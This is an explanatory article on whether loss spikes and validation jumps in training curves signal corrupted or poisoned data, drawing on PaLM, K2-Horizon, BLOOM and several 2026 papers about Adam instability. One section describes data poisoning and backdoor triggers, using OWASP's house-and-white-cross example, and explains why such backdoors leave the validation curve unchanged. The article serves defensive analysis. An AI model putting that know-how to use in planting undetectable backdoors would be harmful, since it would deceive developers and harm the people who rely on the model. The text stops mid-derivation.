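# Loss spikes and validation jumps as signs of corrupted training data

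## Training curves, spikes and the kinds of corrupted data

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and changing the weights slightly to reduce the error. The measure of error is called the loss, and engineers follow a training run mainly by watching the loss curve, a plot of the loss over time. The curve usually falls fast at the start and slowly afterwards. Sometimes, though, it jumps upward within a few steps, or a test score that had been improving for weeks drops between one measurement and the next.

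When the loss spikes, engineers often suspect the training data. It may contain garbage scraped from the web, mislabelled images, or examples planted by an attacker. Security guidance recommends that developers monitor the loss for signs of tampering. But a badly chosen learning rate, a rounding error or a faulty chip can also make the loss spike, even when nothing is wrong with the data. How strongly a spike suggests corrupted data therefore depends on how often each of these causes produces one.

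### One training step

Take a language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. At each step the training software draws a batch, the set of examples used for that step, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that really came next:

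$$L = -\ln p$$

A language model's loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, 4.61 for one in a hundred, and about 10.8 for a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens. The training loss at each step is the average over the batch. Image classifiers commonly use the same formula, with the correct label in place of the next token.

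The software then computes the gradient, a vector with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the batch's loss would change if that weight grew a little. The overall size of this vector is the gradient norm. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, each weight moves a short way against its gradient:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, so if $\eta$ is too large, the weights can overshoot the region of low loss and end up at a higher loss than before.

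Large models mostly train with a refinement called Adam, which O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Model Training Patterns* counts among the de facto optimizers of modern machine learning frameworks. For every weight Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}$$

The average of the squares follows the same rule with its own constant, $\beta_2$:

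$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small in the first steps, so Adam corrects them and then updates the weight:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $m$ averages over roughly the last ten steps and $v$ over roughly the last thousand. Because the update is divided by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, a weight with a steady gradient moves by about $\eta$ per step, regardless of the gradient's size.

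The difference in memory matters when the gradient changes abruptly. Suppose a weight's gradient stays at 0.001 for thousands of steps, then jumps to 1. The short average rises to about 0.10, but the square root of the long average of squares rises only to about 0.03. The weight therefore moves by about three times the learning rate in one step, just when its gradient least resembles those of earlier steps. Any sufficiently abrupt change in the gradient has this effect, whatever its cause.

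### From steps to curves

A training curve shows the loss of each batch against the step number, often with some smoothing. Each point is an average, so a few strange examples in a large batch hardly move it. Suppose one document in a thousand is garbage, with a loss of 10 nats per token instead of the usual 2.5. If the documents are equally long, the batch average rises from 2.5 to 2.5075, a change too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between batches. In a batch of eight, one such document would raise the average to 3.44.

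Bad examples can also raise the loss by changing the weights. Training software measures a batch's loss before applying that batch's update. Text that is merely hard to predict therefore raises the loss only at its own step. If the update damages the model, the loss rises from the next step onward, on batches that may be ordinary, so the batch at the top of a spike may not be the one that caused it.

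The validation curve comes from held-out examples, which the model never trains on. Engineers measure the loss or accuracy on the same set each time, so a change between two measurements normally reflects a change in the weights, though it can also reflect a change in the evaluation software. These measurements take time, so teams space them out, often by hundreds or thousands of steps. Google's *How can optimization failures be debugged and mitigated?* warns that common schedules miss some very early instabilities. It suggests a run of about 500 steps at twice the best known learning rate, with an evaluation at every step.

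Teams also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and usually of Adam's running averages, so that they can resume training from them. A rollback restarts training from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one. It is the usual way to rescue a damaged run, and it also lets engineers experiment by replaying the same stretch of training with one thing changed.

### Spikes, divergences, plateaus and jumps

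A loss spike is a sudden rise of the training loss above its recent level, from which the run usually recovers. In a divergence, it does not recover. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) sorts spikes into those that recover quickly, slowly or never fully. Many of its example curves come from the work that led to BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on which Bekman was an engineer. BLOOM's own run had a single spike, which recovered within 200 steps. An earlier 13-billion-weight experiment had many spikes, some of them huge, and the loss soon returned to its previous level each time. One attempt at a 104-billion-weight model spiked, began to recover, and then diverged. Other attempts at that model diverged without a spike beforehand. The height of a spike is therefore a poor guide to its harm, and while the loss is still climbing, an engineer cannot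 tell a spike from the start of a divergence.

In a plateau, the loss stays high and stops improving, without the sudden change seen in a spike. Lightly's *Model Instability Debugging*, the documentation of a training tool, lists a high plateau, spikes and worsening validation metrics as common symptoms of an unstable run. It adds that a learning rate set too low can also cause a plateau.

A validation jump is a sudden worsening of the validation loss or score between two measurements. It can occur while the training loss keeps falling, because the two are measured on different examples. It differs from the gradual worsening that comes with overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training examples more and more closely and does worse on new ones. However, a gradual worsening over 2,000 steps can look like a sudden jump if nobody measured in between.

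It also helps to plot the loss separately for each data source, because a combined curve doesn't show whether a spike occurred on one source or several. Engineers did this for two types of dataset while training IDEFICS, an 80-billion-parameter model of images and text. Bekman and Foreman report that some spikes appeared on both at once and others on only one. Damage to weights that the whole model uses should raise the loss on both. A spike on only one source is a stronger reason to inspect that source, although the fault could equally lie in the weights used mainly to process it.

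### What can be wrong with the data

Corrupted data are training data that differ from what the developer intended, whether by accident or through deliberate tampering. Web scrapes can accidentally include noise, such as broken encodings, menus and strings of random characters. Filters can miss duplicate documents or phrases repeated for pages. Annotators can attach wrong labels to valid inputs. These faults can affect the loss differently. Random characters have a high loss because they are unpredictable, while a phrase on its fiftieth repetition has a low loss because it is easy to predict. A wrong label produces a high loss until the model memorises the example, after which the loss on that example may look normal.

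Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, classifies it by the attacker's aim. Its *3. Development-time threats* defines sabotage as poisoning that spoils the model's output on regular inputs. For example, an attacker might add pictures of houses labelled as fighter planes to the training set of an autonomous missile. The developer has a fair chance of noticing, because a good test set contains houses. The attacker can instead mislabel only houses with white crosses on their doors, which a test set is unlikely to include, and later paint a cross on the house they want the missile to hit.

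The white cross is a trigger. It sets off a backdoor, which is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains the chosen trigger. OWASP groups backdoors with targeted poisoning in general, but an attack can also target a single input that has no trigger, such as one photograph that the attacker wants a classifier to misread. In both cases the attacker wants the model to work normally on all other inputs. The validation set almost never contains the trigger or the targeted input, so a successful attack of this kind should not move the validation curve. OWASP accordingly rates sabotage as relatively easy to detect and backdoors as hard.

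It may be impossible to tell from a false example whether someone planted it deliberately. OWASP notes that false facts in web documents can come from accidents or from attackers, and places the accidental case outside the scope of security. Loss depends on the text and the model's weights, so the same false document produces the same loss whoever wrote it. Even a spike that certainly came from bad data would therefore not show whether the data was corrupted on purpose.

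Two further faults leave every example intact. Bad shuffling can put thousands of similar documents next to one another, so that the model trains on them all at once. Faulty hardware can return a wrong result without an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption, although it damages the computation and not the dataset on disk.

### The claim in its advocates' words

*LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in OWASP's list of the ten main security risks to applications built on language models, recommends ten preventive measures. The ninth is to "Monitor training loss and analyze model behavior for signs of poisoning." Researchers had already proposed detecting poisoning from the loss by 2017. OWASP doesn't say how often poisoning disturbs the loss or how large a disturbance should count as a sign. It also warns that a backdoor may leave a model's behaviour unchanged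 until the trigger appears, so loss monitoring shows most promise against cruder attacks.

In its separate guidance on development-time threats, OWASP tells developers of autonomous agents to watch for "unexpected loss landscapes" during training. A loss landscape is ordinarily the loss as a function of all the weights. Nobody can plot that in full for a large model, so the advice presumably refers to the loss curve. OWASP (2026) has since issued a new edition of the top ten, dated August 3, 2026. According to Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, poisoning is now the fifth entry and is hard to catch because a poisoned system usually keeps working.

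Engineers make a broader claim, about bad data of any origin. In a chapter of Bekman's *Machine Learning Engineering Open Book* (2023), a handbook on training large models, Bekman and Foreman write that spikes "usually happen because of a bad data pocket." They trace such pockets to poor shuffling or to garbage from websites, so the claim covers the order of the data as well as their content. It is based on long experience, but they call many of the chapter's explanations "educated guesses". They add that anyone who studies the batch before a spike will probably find nothing unusual, since the trouble often begins many steps earlier.

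That last observation explains why a search of the batch can fail even when data were the cause, but it also removes the most direct way of confirming that they were. The strongest example in the chapter is also hard to confirm. The 104-billion-weight experiments kept diverging, and the engineers thought the main obstacles were a low-precision number format and data full of garbage. For BLOOM they changed the format, used much cleaner data and added a normalization layer, and training went almost perfectly. In a companion chapter, *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (2024), Bekman and Foreman describe another change that they also call crucial. The default spread of the random initial weights, 0.02, had been far too wide for the 104-billion-weight model, so the engineers used about 0.0048 for BLOOM. Because at least four things changed, the comparison cannot show how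 much the cleaner data contributed.

General debugging advice is less specific about the cause. For a loss that oscillates erratically, a Google lesson lists removing bad examples and lowering the learning rate as equally good responses, along with cutting the training set to a tiny number of trustworthy examples. The last is the most informative, because if the loss still oscillates on data known to be good, something other than bad data is causing it.

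### What a sign is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a run is poisoned once an engineer has seen a spike:

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{spike}) = \frac{P(\text{spike} \mid \text{poisoned})\,P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{spike} \mid \text{poisoned})\,P(\text{poisoned}) + P(\text{spike} \mid \text{clean})\,P(\text{clean})}$$

The probability that a run with a loss spike was poisoned depends on three quantities. The base rate, or prior, is the share of all runs that are poisoned. The sensitivity is the share of poisoned runs that spike. The false-alarm rate is the share of unpoisoned runs that spike, including runs with faulty chips or accidentally corrupted data.

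All the numbers that follow are invented, to show the arithmetic. Let 1% of runs be poisoned. If spikes occur in 90% of poisoned runs and also in 90% of clean ones, the probability after a spike is still 1%. A sensitivity of 90% sounds impressive, and here it is worth nothing. Now let spikes occur in 90% of poisoned runs and in only 9% of clean ones. Among 10,000 runs the counts would be:

| | Spike | No spike | Total |
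|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 891 | 9,009 | 9,900 |
| Total | 981 | 9,019 | 10,000 |

Of the 981 runs with a spike, 90 are poisoned, or about 9%. A spike therefore raises the probability of poisoning about ninefold from the 1% prior, but an engineer who blamed every spike on poisoning would still be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Spikes would have to be 99 times as common in poisoned runs as in clean ones to raise the probability from 1% to 50%.

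Of the 9,019 runs without a spike, 10 are poisoned, or about 0.1%. A smooth curve is reassuring here only because the example assumes that nine in ten poisoned runs spike. If a backdoor doesn't affect the curve, spikes are equally common in poisoned and clean runs, so a smooth curve leaves the probability of poisoning at 1%.

The engineers' claim and the security claim also differ in their base rates. Accidental corruption is surely much more common than sabotage. Suppose it affects 20% of runs, and spikes are again ten times as common in those runs, appearing in 90% of them and 9% of the others. A spike then raises the probability of accidental corruption to about 71%. On these figures, an engineer would be right to look for bad data after a spike, but would still have little reason to suspect an attacker.

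## PaLM and K2-Horizon: replaying the batches where spikes occurred

If a short stretch of bad text is enough to cause a spike, training on it again should cause another. Google's engineers tested this in 2022 with PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. PaLM's loss spiked roughly 20 times during training according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, but dozens of times according to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023). After a spike, the engineers resumed training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it. They skipped the roughly 200 to 500 batches that the model had seen just before and during the spike, and the spike did not come back.

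No spike occurred when the engineers skipped the batches. As a control, they also trained the model on those batches from a different checkpoint, and again there was no spike, which suggests that the batches alone did not cause the spikes.

### What the PaLM control rules out

The control rules out the simplest explanation, that the batches were full of text no model could predict. Random characters have a high loss at any checkpoint, so they would have raised the loss in the replay too. The control also rules out batches so damaging that training on them would cause a spike whatever the model's weights. Both conclusions hold only for the spikes Google replayed.

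The control does not show that the batches played no part. The three results fit together if a spike needs a particular batch and also a model in a susceptible state:

| Starting point | Batches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | Original | Spike |
| Checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike | Original ones skipped | No spike |
| A different checkpoint | Original | No spike |

Molybog and colleagues explain the PaLM results by arguing that Adam can leave a model in a susceptible state, in which one batch with an unusually large gradient can start a chain reaction. In their account, skipping that batch prevents the spike by removing the trigger, but the same batch would not harm a model in a more stable state.

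*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, also attributes spikes to interactions between the data and the optimizer's state. When Ling's loss spiked, the training software skipped the update and randomly mixed the skipped examples into later batches. If the spike persisted, the software also lowered the learning rate. The Ling team evidently did not consider the examples bad, since it trained on them again. It reports that benchmark scores kept improving.

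The run that skipped the batches is weaker evidence than it seems. Spikes are rare, and most stretches of a few hundred steps contain none, whatever the text. To show that skipping made the difference, the engineers would have had to restart from the same checkpoint, keep the batches, and see the spike again. Molybog and colleagues mention no such test. Their experience at Meta also suggests that skipping is often unnecessary. They trained a 546-billion-weight model with different hardware, software and data from PaLM's, and it spiked too, but most of those spikes subsided within about a dozen steps as training continued. *COPUS* recounts that the team behind OPT, another large language model, lowered the learning rate before restarting. If several remedies all end the spikes, the success of any one of them is weak evidence about the cause.

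### Counting spikes in K2-Horizon

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published a much fuller record, including the logs, checkpoints and pre-training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of six language models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. The team trained the largest model in two phases with separate step counters, so there are seven training chains in all.

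To count spikes the team used a detector from *K2-V2* (2025), the report on its earlier 70-billion-weight model. The detector measures how far the current loss $y_t$ lies above its recent level, in units of the run's usual fluctuation:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,D_t}, \qquad D_t = \text{the median of } |y_s - m_s| \text{ over the steps } s \text{ in } W_t$$

Here $W_t$ is a window covering the most recent 1% of the run's planned length, and $m_t$ is the median loss in that window. $D_t$ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between the loss and the rolling median. The factor 1.4826 rescales $D_t$ so that the denominator equals the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed.

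For example, suppose the recent losses, sorted by size, are 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, and the rolling median has stayed at 0.89. Their distances from the median are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, and the median of those distances is 0.01. One unit of $z$ is therefore about 0.0148 nats. A new loss of 0.95 has a $z$ of about 4, and a loss of 1.07 has a $z$ of about 12.

The detector flags any step with $z$ above 5, which in this example means any loss above about 0.964. It uses medians because an earlier spike hardly affects them. Adding an eighth loss of 18 to the window would raise the average from 0.89 to about 3, but the median only to 0.895. A detector that used the average would then miss almost all later spikes.

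The team counted spikes in episodes, each starting at the first step with $z$ above 5 and ending once $z$ had stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. It counted episodes separately on the final trajectory (the chain of checkpoints that led to the finished model) and on branches that it discarded when it resumed from a checkpoint. The rates in the table come from these counts.

| Training chain | Steps | Episodes on the final trajectory | Per 100,000 steps | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
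|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 10.8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 20.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 36.6 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 9.1 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 2.7 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 39.5 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 29.6 | 38 | 11 |
| All | 5,450,000 | 977 | 17.9 | 339 | 105 |

These 977 episodes are not comparable with PaLM's 20 or so spikes, which were bad enough for engineers to step in. Many of the K2 episodes were very short. In the flagship's first phase, half of those on the final trajectory lasted four steps or fewer. One single-step episode took the loss from 0.89 to 1.07, and training continued unaffected. But some were far larger. The median episode in that phase peaked at a $z$ of about 17, and the largest at about 950.

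The number of discarded episodes needs care as well, because the team counted a spike again each time a replay ran into it.

Even so, the table gives a rough idea of how common spikes are when nobody suspects the data. Every chain had at least 30 episodes. With a detector this sensitive, practically every long run shows spikes, so their presence alone can't raise the probability of poisoning. Only their number, size or timing could be informative, but the rate varied almost fifteenfold between chains, none of which was known to be poisoned.

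The timing of spikes seems to depend on the learning rate. In the earlier 70-billion-weight model, the vast majority of spikes fell in the first 40% of training. Across the newer chains only about half did, though the figure for the 0.9B model was 91%. The team lowered the learning rate steadily during that run, as it had for the older model, but held it at the peak in the other new runs. *K2-Horizon* gives this as the likely reason but does not test it. Bad documents would be a poor explanation for the early spikes if the data were well shuffled, since they should then appear as often late in a run as early.

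The flagship's second phase had fewer episodes and fewer rollbacks than its first. The team switched to a new data mixture and discarded the optimizer's state at the same point, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### A warning of ten steps

Bekman and Foreman observed that trouble often starts many steps before a spike, so it might be possible to catch it early. The gradient norm is the obvious signal to monitor. The K2 team used the gradient norm over the preceding steps to model the probability that a spike begins at a given step, controlling for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes.

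The gradient norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. For each standard deviation that its logarithm was elevated over those steps, the odds of a spike were multiplied by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Elevations 11 to 100 steps before a spike made no measurable difference. The team doubts that even the ten-step signal is a real warning, because it may be the start of the spike itself.

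The gradient norm would be nearly useless as an alarm. About one step in 2,500 on the flagship's first-phase trajectory begins a spike episode, and a gradient norm one standard deviation above normal would raise that chance only to about one in 1,300.

The overall gradient norm may be too coarse a measure. In Meta's 546-billion-parameter model, Molybog and colleagues found that gradients were normally orders of magnitude smaller in the early layers than in later ones. Around the spikes they examined, the early-layer gradients rose sharply one step before the loss did. The other layers dominate the overall norm, so it could hide even a large change in these small gradients, though a one-step warning is not much use.

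### Two models trained on the same batches

The K2 team's training plan also happened to include a test similar to PaLM's control. Four of the team's models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, each in one of two orders. The 3.7B and 36B models shared one order, so they saw the same batch at every step, and the 7B and 32B models shared the other. If bad batches were enough to cause spikes, the models in each pair should have spiked at the same steps and about equally often.

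On identical batches, the 3.7B model had 225 spike episodes and the 36B model had 30, while the 7B model had 403 and the 32B model had 100.

These totals also show that most of the smaller models' episodes did not start at the same step as an episode in the larger model. The 36B model had only 30 episodes, so at least 195 of the 3.7B model's episodes started on batches that set off none in the 36B model. By the same reasoning, at least 303 of the 7B model's 403 episodes started at steps where no episode began in the 32B model. Including the discarded branches changes these figures only slightly.

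The 7B model trained at twice the learning rate of the 32B model, which may explain some of the gap between them. That explanation doesn't apply to the 3.7B and 36B models, which had the same peak learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that continually shrinks the weights). They differed in size and design. The 36B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and it has a modified attention mechanism.

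*K2-Horizon* does not compare the exact steps at which the paired models spiked, so some of the remaining episodes may have coincided. The team has published the logs needed to check. If the 3.7B model's episodes were scattered at random over 1.1 million steps, the probability that one started within ten steps of any given step would be about 0.4%. The 36B model's 30 episodes would then produce about 0.1 matches by chance, or somewhat more if spikes cluster. Even three or four matches would suggest that some batches triggered spikes in both models.

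The K2-Horizon models also trained on text that contained errors. About 10 trillion of the tokens used across the project were synthetic, and the team left most of that text unverified. It filtered out truncated text and endless loops, but it did not check mathematical solutions against reference answers or run the generated code, reasoning that a wrong answer amounts to a few mislabelled tokens in a document with thousands of useful ones. These errors are not corrupted data in the strict sense, because the developers knowingly accepted them, but the loss would be the same if the developers had been unaware of them. The 36B model trained on this corpus for 1.1 million steps, with 30 loss-spike episodes on its final trajectory.

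### The spike at step 199,538

The most revealing replay came in the flagship's first phase, after the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 around step 199,555. The run restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same step. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542.

The run then went back much further, to step 196,000. This time it passed the point where it had spiked before without spiking again, and so did four later resumes at step 199,500. But spikes then appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and later near step 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, but it got past the last spike only after a rollback to step 200,000.

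The forty attempts were partly due to an automatic monitor that restarts the run after a large, sustained rise in training loss. The team deliberately set no limit on how many times the monitor can reload the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures at one step would alert an engineer, who could then decide how far to roll back.

What we can infer about the data from these replays depends on whether each attempt used the same batches. *K2-Horizon* describes the attempts as replays of the same steps but doesn't explicitly state that the flagship model trained on the same batches again. It probably did, judging by the paired 7B and 32B models. Those two trained on the same batch as each other at every step, even though the 7B model went through 43 rollbacks and the 32B model through 13. This is hard to explain unless the training software, which the flagship also used, ties each batch to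 its step number, so that a rollback repeats the same batches.

On that assumption, the episode provides the test missing from the accounts of PaLM. Training from the same checkpoint on the same batches produced a spike in five cases out of six, within the same five steps. Random accidents would not keep occurring at the same point. After the deeper rollback, the model trained on the same batches with different weights, and the loss did not spike. Something was therefore already wrong with the checkpoint at step 199,500, at least 38 steps before the loss spiked. The gradient norm gives less warning than that on average.

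There is less evidence on whether the spike depended on particular batches. The team reports no attempt to restart from step 199,500 with different batches. The weakened model may have needed a particular batch near step 199,538 to spike, or it may have been about to spike on any text. The timing of the original spike is slight evidence against a single toxic batch, since it came near step 199,555, about 15 steps after the point where most of the replays failed.

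Rolling back 500 steps was enough to get past the forty failures near step 200,520, though an engineer who saw only those failures could reasonably have blamed the data there. A spike that recurs after each restart from the latest checkpoint may mean that the checkpoint is bad.

Another first-phase spike fits the same pattern. The loss began to climb at step 84,114, reached 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run went back to step 82,001, and the loss did not rise over the same steps in the final trajectory. The flagship had 40 rollbacks, 35 of which followed a spike, and the longest went back 4,217 steps.

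### Whether the spike harmed the model

A rollback discards completed training, so it makes sense only if the spike has damaged the model or is about to. Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked for damage in *BioMatrix*. They took language models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights and trained them further on 304 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with encoded molecules and proteins. The loss of both models spiked several times, mostly early and midway through training, and recovered within a few steps without intervention. Validation loss was essentially the same in checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike, and later checkpoints continued to improve.

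They think the most likely trigger was an occasional batch with a large gradient, caused by mixing very different kinds of data. This is a reasonable guess, and it would mean the spikes came from legitimate variety in the data rather than corruption. However, they did not test it by replaying the batches or training on each kind of data separately.

Their reassuring result applies to short spikes. In its earlier model, *K2-V2*, the K2 team ignored narrow spikes and rolled back only the wide ones, because it had noticed that wide spikes sometimes lowered scores on later tests. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that wide spikes can push benchmark results close to random guessing.

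### Masking tokens, changing the context and skipping batches

Replaying a whole batch tests millions of tokens as a single unit. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) examined spikes in finer detail, using small models that they could risk ruining. Most of the paper is about a slower kind of failure linked to rounding error, but its tests of short, recoverable spikes are more relevant to the training data.

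In a model with 162 million weights, a small share of tokens, some with losses above 100 nats, accounted for most of a spike's height. The researchers then retrained the model with a filter that left out tokens whose losses were extreme compared with those over the previous 256 steps. Leaving out as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the visible spikes. Their standard batch contained 262,144 tokens, so 0.2% is about 520 tokens. If each had a loss of 100 nats, together they would add 0.2 nats to the batch average.

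Masking removed the spikes, which on its own would support cleaning the data, but it also consistently slowed the model's progress. The filter was also discarding something useful, since surprising tokens are often the ones a model can learn the most from.

The researchers next examined the model's worst prediction on the validation text at the peak of a spike. The passage was about the 50th commemoration of a war. After "Command", the correct next token was "ery", forming "Commandery", but the model assigned almost all its probability to the unrelated ending "ible". Its loss on the correct token was 610 nats, or a probability of about $10^{-265}$.

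They then replaced "Command" with a comma and left everything else unchanged, including the correct next token, "ery". The loss fell to 12.7 nats, still worse than the 10.8 nats of a model guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. A high loss is expected here because "ery" is very unlikely to follow a comma. The logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, also returned to their usual range. The highest fell from 782 to 95, and their standard deviation fell from about 122 to 7. Changes elsewhere in the passage and other replacement tokens had similar effects.

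The passage's only flaw was a missing space after a full stop. Sorting the text by loss at the height of the spike would have put a harmless sentence about a commandery at the top. Its extreme loss came from how the model's weights processed that context at that moment. High loss during a spike is therefore poor evidence that a document is bad, and a filter based on it could discard good text.

For the last of these tests, Chen and colleagues used a procedure that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had suggested in 2024. The software skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its level over the previous 1,000 steps, and restored the optimizer's state from one or two steps earlier. More spikes followed within a few steps, so skipping batches had only delayed the problem.

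Skipping batches worked for PaLM but not for Chen and colleagues, perhaps because Google went back much further. Google restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped hundreds of batches. Chen and colleagues restored a state from only a step or two earlier, when the model was presumably already unstable. Distance also mattered for the flagship model in *K2-Horizon*. Restarts 20 or 40 steps before the trouble usually failed, while rollbacks of hundreds or thousands of steps got past it. For PaLM, going back to an earlier checkpoint may have mattered more than skipping the batches.

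Chen and colleagues conclude in one place that an instability in the weights and the optimizer's state causes spikes, and that individual batches do not trigger them. Elsewhere they distinguish the immediate trigger of a spike from the instability that makes the model susceptible. The second account fits their results better, because one token in the context was enough to switch an extreme loss on or off, so the data clearly had some influence on when and where the instability appeared.

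Changing the model stopped the spikes, which skipping batches had not done. The normalization layers in the spiking models, which rescale the numbers passing through the network to a standard size, had no learnable weights. The researchers compared five pairs of runs, adding learnable multipliers to these layers in one run of each pair and keeping the random seed and every other setting the same. All five original runs spiked, and all five altered runs trained smoothly.

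Chen and colleagues had to raise the learning rate well above normal to get spikes in such small models. The masking test used a peak rate of 0.15, nearly 200 times the peak for the smallest K2-Horizon model. They acknowledge that their findings may not fully carry over to spikes in larger models at ordinary settings.

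## Learning rate and the Adam optimizer: spikes produced on clean data

Chen and colleagues needed a high learning rate to produce their spikes. A high learning rate can make the loss rise even in a problem with one weight and no training examples, where bad data cannot be the cause.

### The curvature threshold

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight $\theta$ and has the shape of a parabola:

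$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$$

The loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$. The constant $\lambda$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\lambda\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

Every step multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\lambda$. The weight shrinks towards zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive curvature means

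$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is a curvature of 20. Starting from a loss of 1, ten steps have these effects:

| Curvature | Weight multiplied each step by | Loss multiplied each step by | Loss after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 2.25 | 3,325 |

The factor multiplying the weight is negative in every row, so each step overshoots the minimum. At a curvature of 19, each step leaves the weight a little closer to the minimum, but at 21 it ends up a little farther away, where the gradient is larger, so the next step overshoots by more.

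A real network has many weights, and the curvature differs between directions. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature in all of them, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Overshooting starts there, but the loss can keep falling for a while because the other directions still improve. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, therefore measure the curvature along the gradient $g$. With Hessian $H$, one step of gradient descent changes the loss by approximately

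$$-\eta\,\|g\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^\top H g$$

The first term is the improvement from moving downhill, and the second is the loss that curvature adds back. The loss rises when

$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top H g}{\|g\|^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}$$

This is the same threshold as before, applied to the direction in which the weights move.

Crossing the threshold briefly does little harm. Earlier research found that plain gradient descent often raises the largest eigenvalue to $2/\eta$ and keeps it near that value while the loss falls unevenly, which is called the edge of stability. Bai and colleagues argue that a spike occurs when the curvature stays above the threshold for a sustained period, and that Adam can cause this without any change in the loss function.

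### How Adam's running average causes a spike

Their simplest demonstration uses the parabola with a curvature of 1. Gradient descent converges on it at any learning rate below 2. The researchers ran Adam at learning rates far below that, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The loss fell steadily and then shot up.

Adam divides each step by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, the square root of its running average of squared gradients, so its effective learning rate here is $\eta/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. As the weight approaches the minimum, the gradient shrinks, and the running average shrinks after it. This raises the effective learning rate until it crosses the threshold.

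For these settings the threshold is 38, not 2, because Adam also averages the gradient itself. When a weight overshoots back and forth, successive gradients have opposite signs and partly cancel. If the gradient alternates between $G$ and $-G$, its running average settles at a size of

$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,G = \frac{0.1}{1.9}\,G = \frac{G}{19}$$

The steps are therefore 19 times smaller than they would be without averaging, and the effective learning rate can be 19 times higher before they start to grow. In the experiments, the effective learning rate reached about 38 just before each spike, at every learning rate tested.

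A lower learning rate postpones this kind of spike but doesn't prevent it. With $\eta = 0.01$, the effective rate reaches 38 when $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ falls to about 0.00026, and with $\eta = 0.001$, when it falls to about 0.000026. Bai and colleagues also prove, for Adam without momentum on this parabola, that reducing the learning rate as a power of the step number cannot keep training stable forever if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1. Intuitively, the root of the average can shrink exponentially, which is eventually faster than any power of the step number.

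Adam's update rule also explains why the loss climbs so far before recovering. The rule for the average of squares is equivalent to

$$v_t - v_{t-1} = (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

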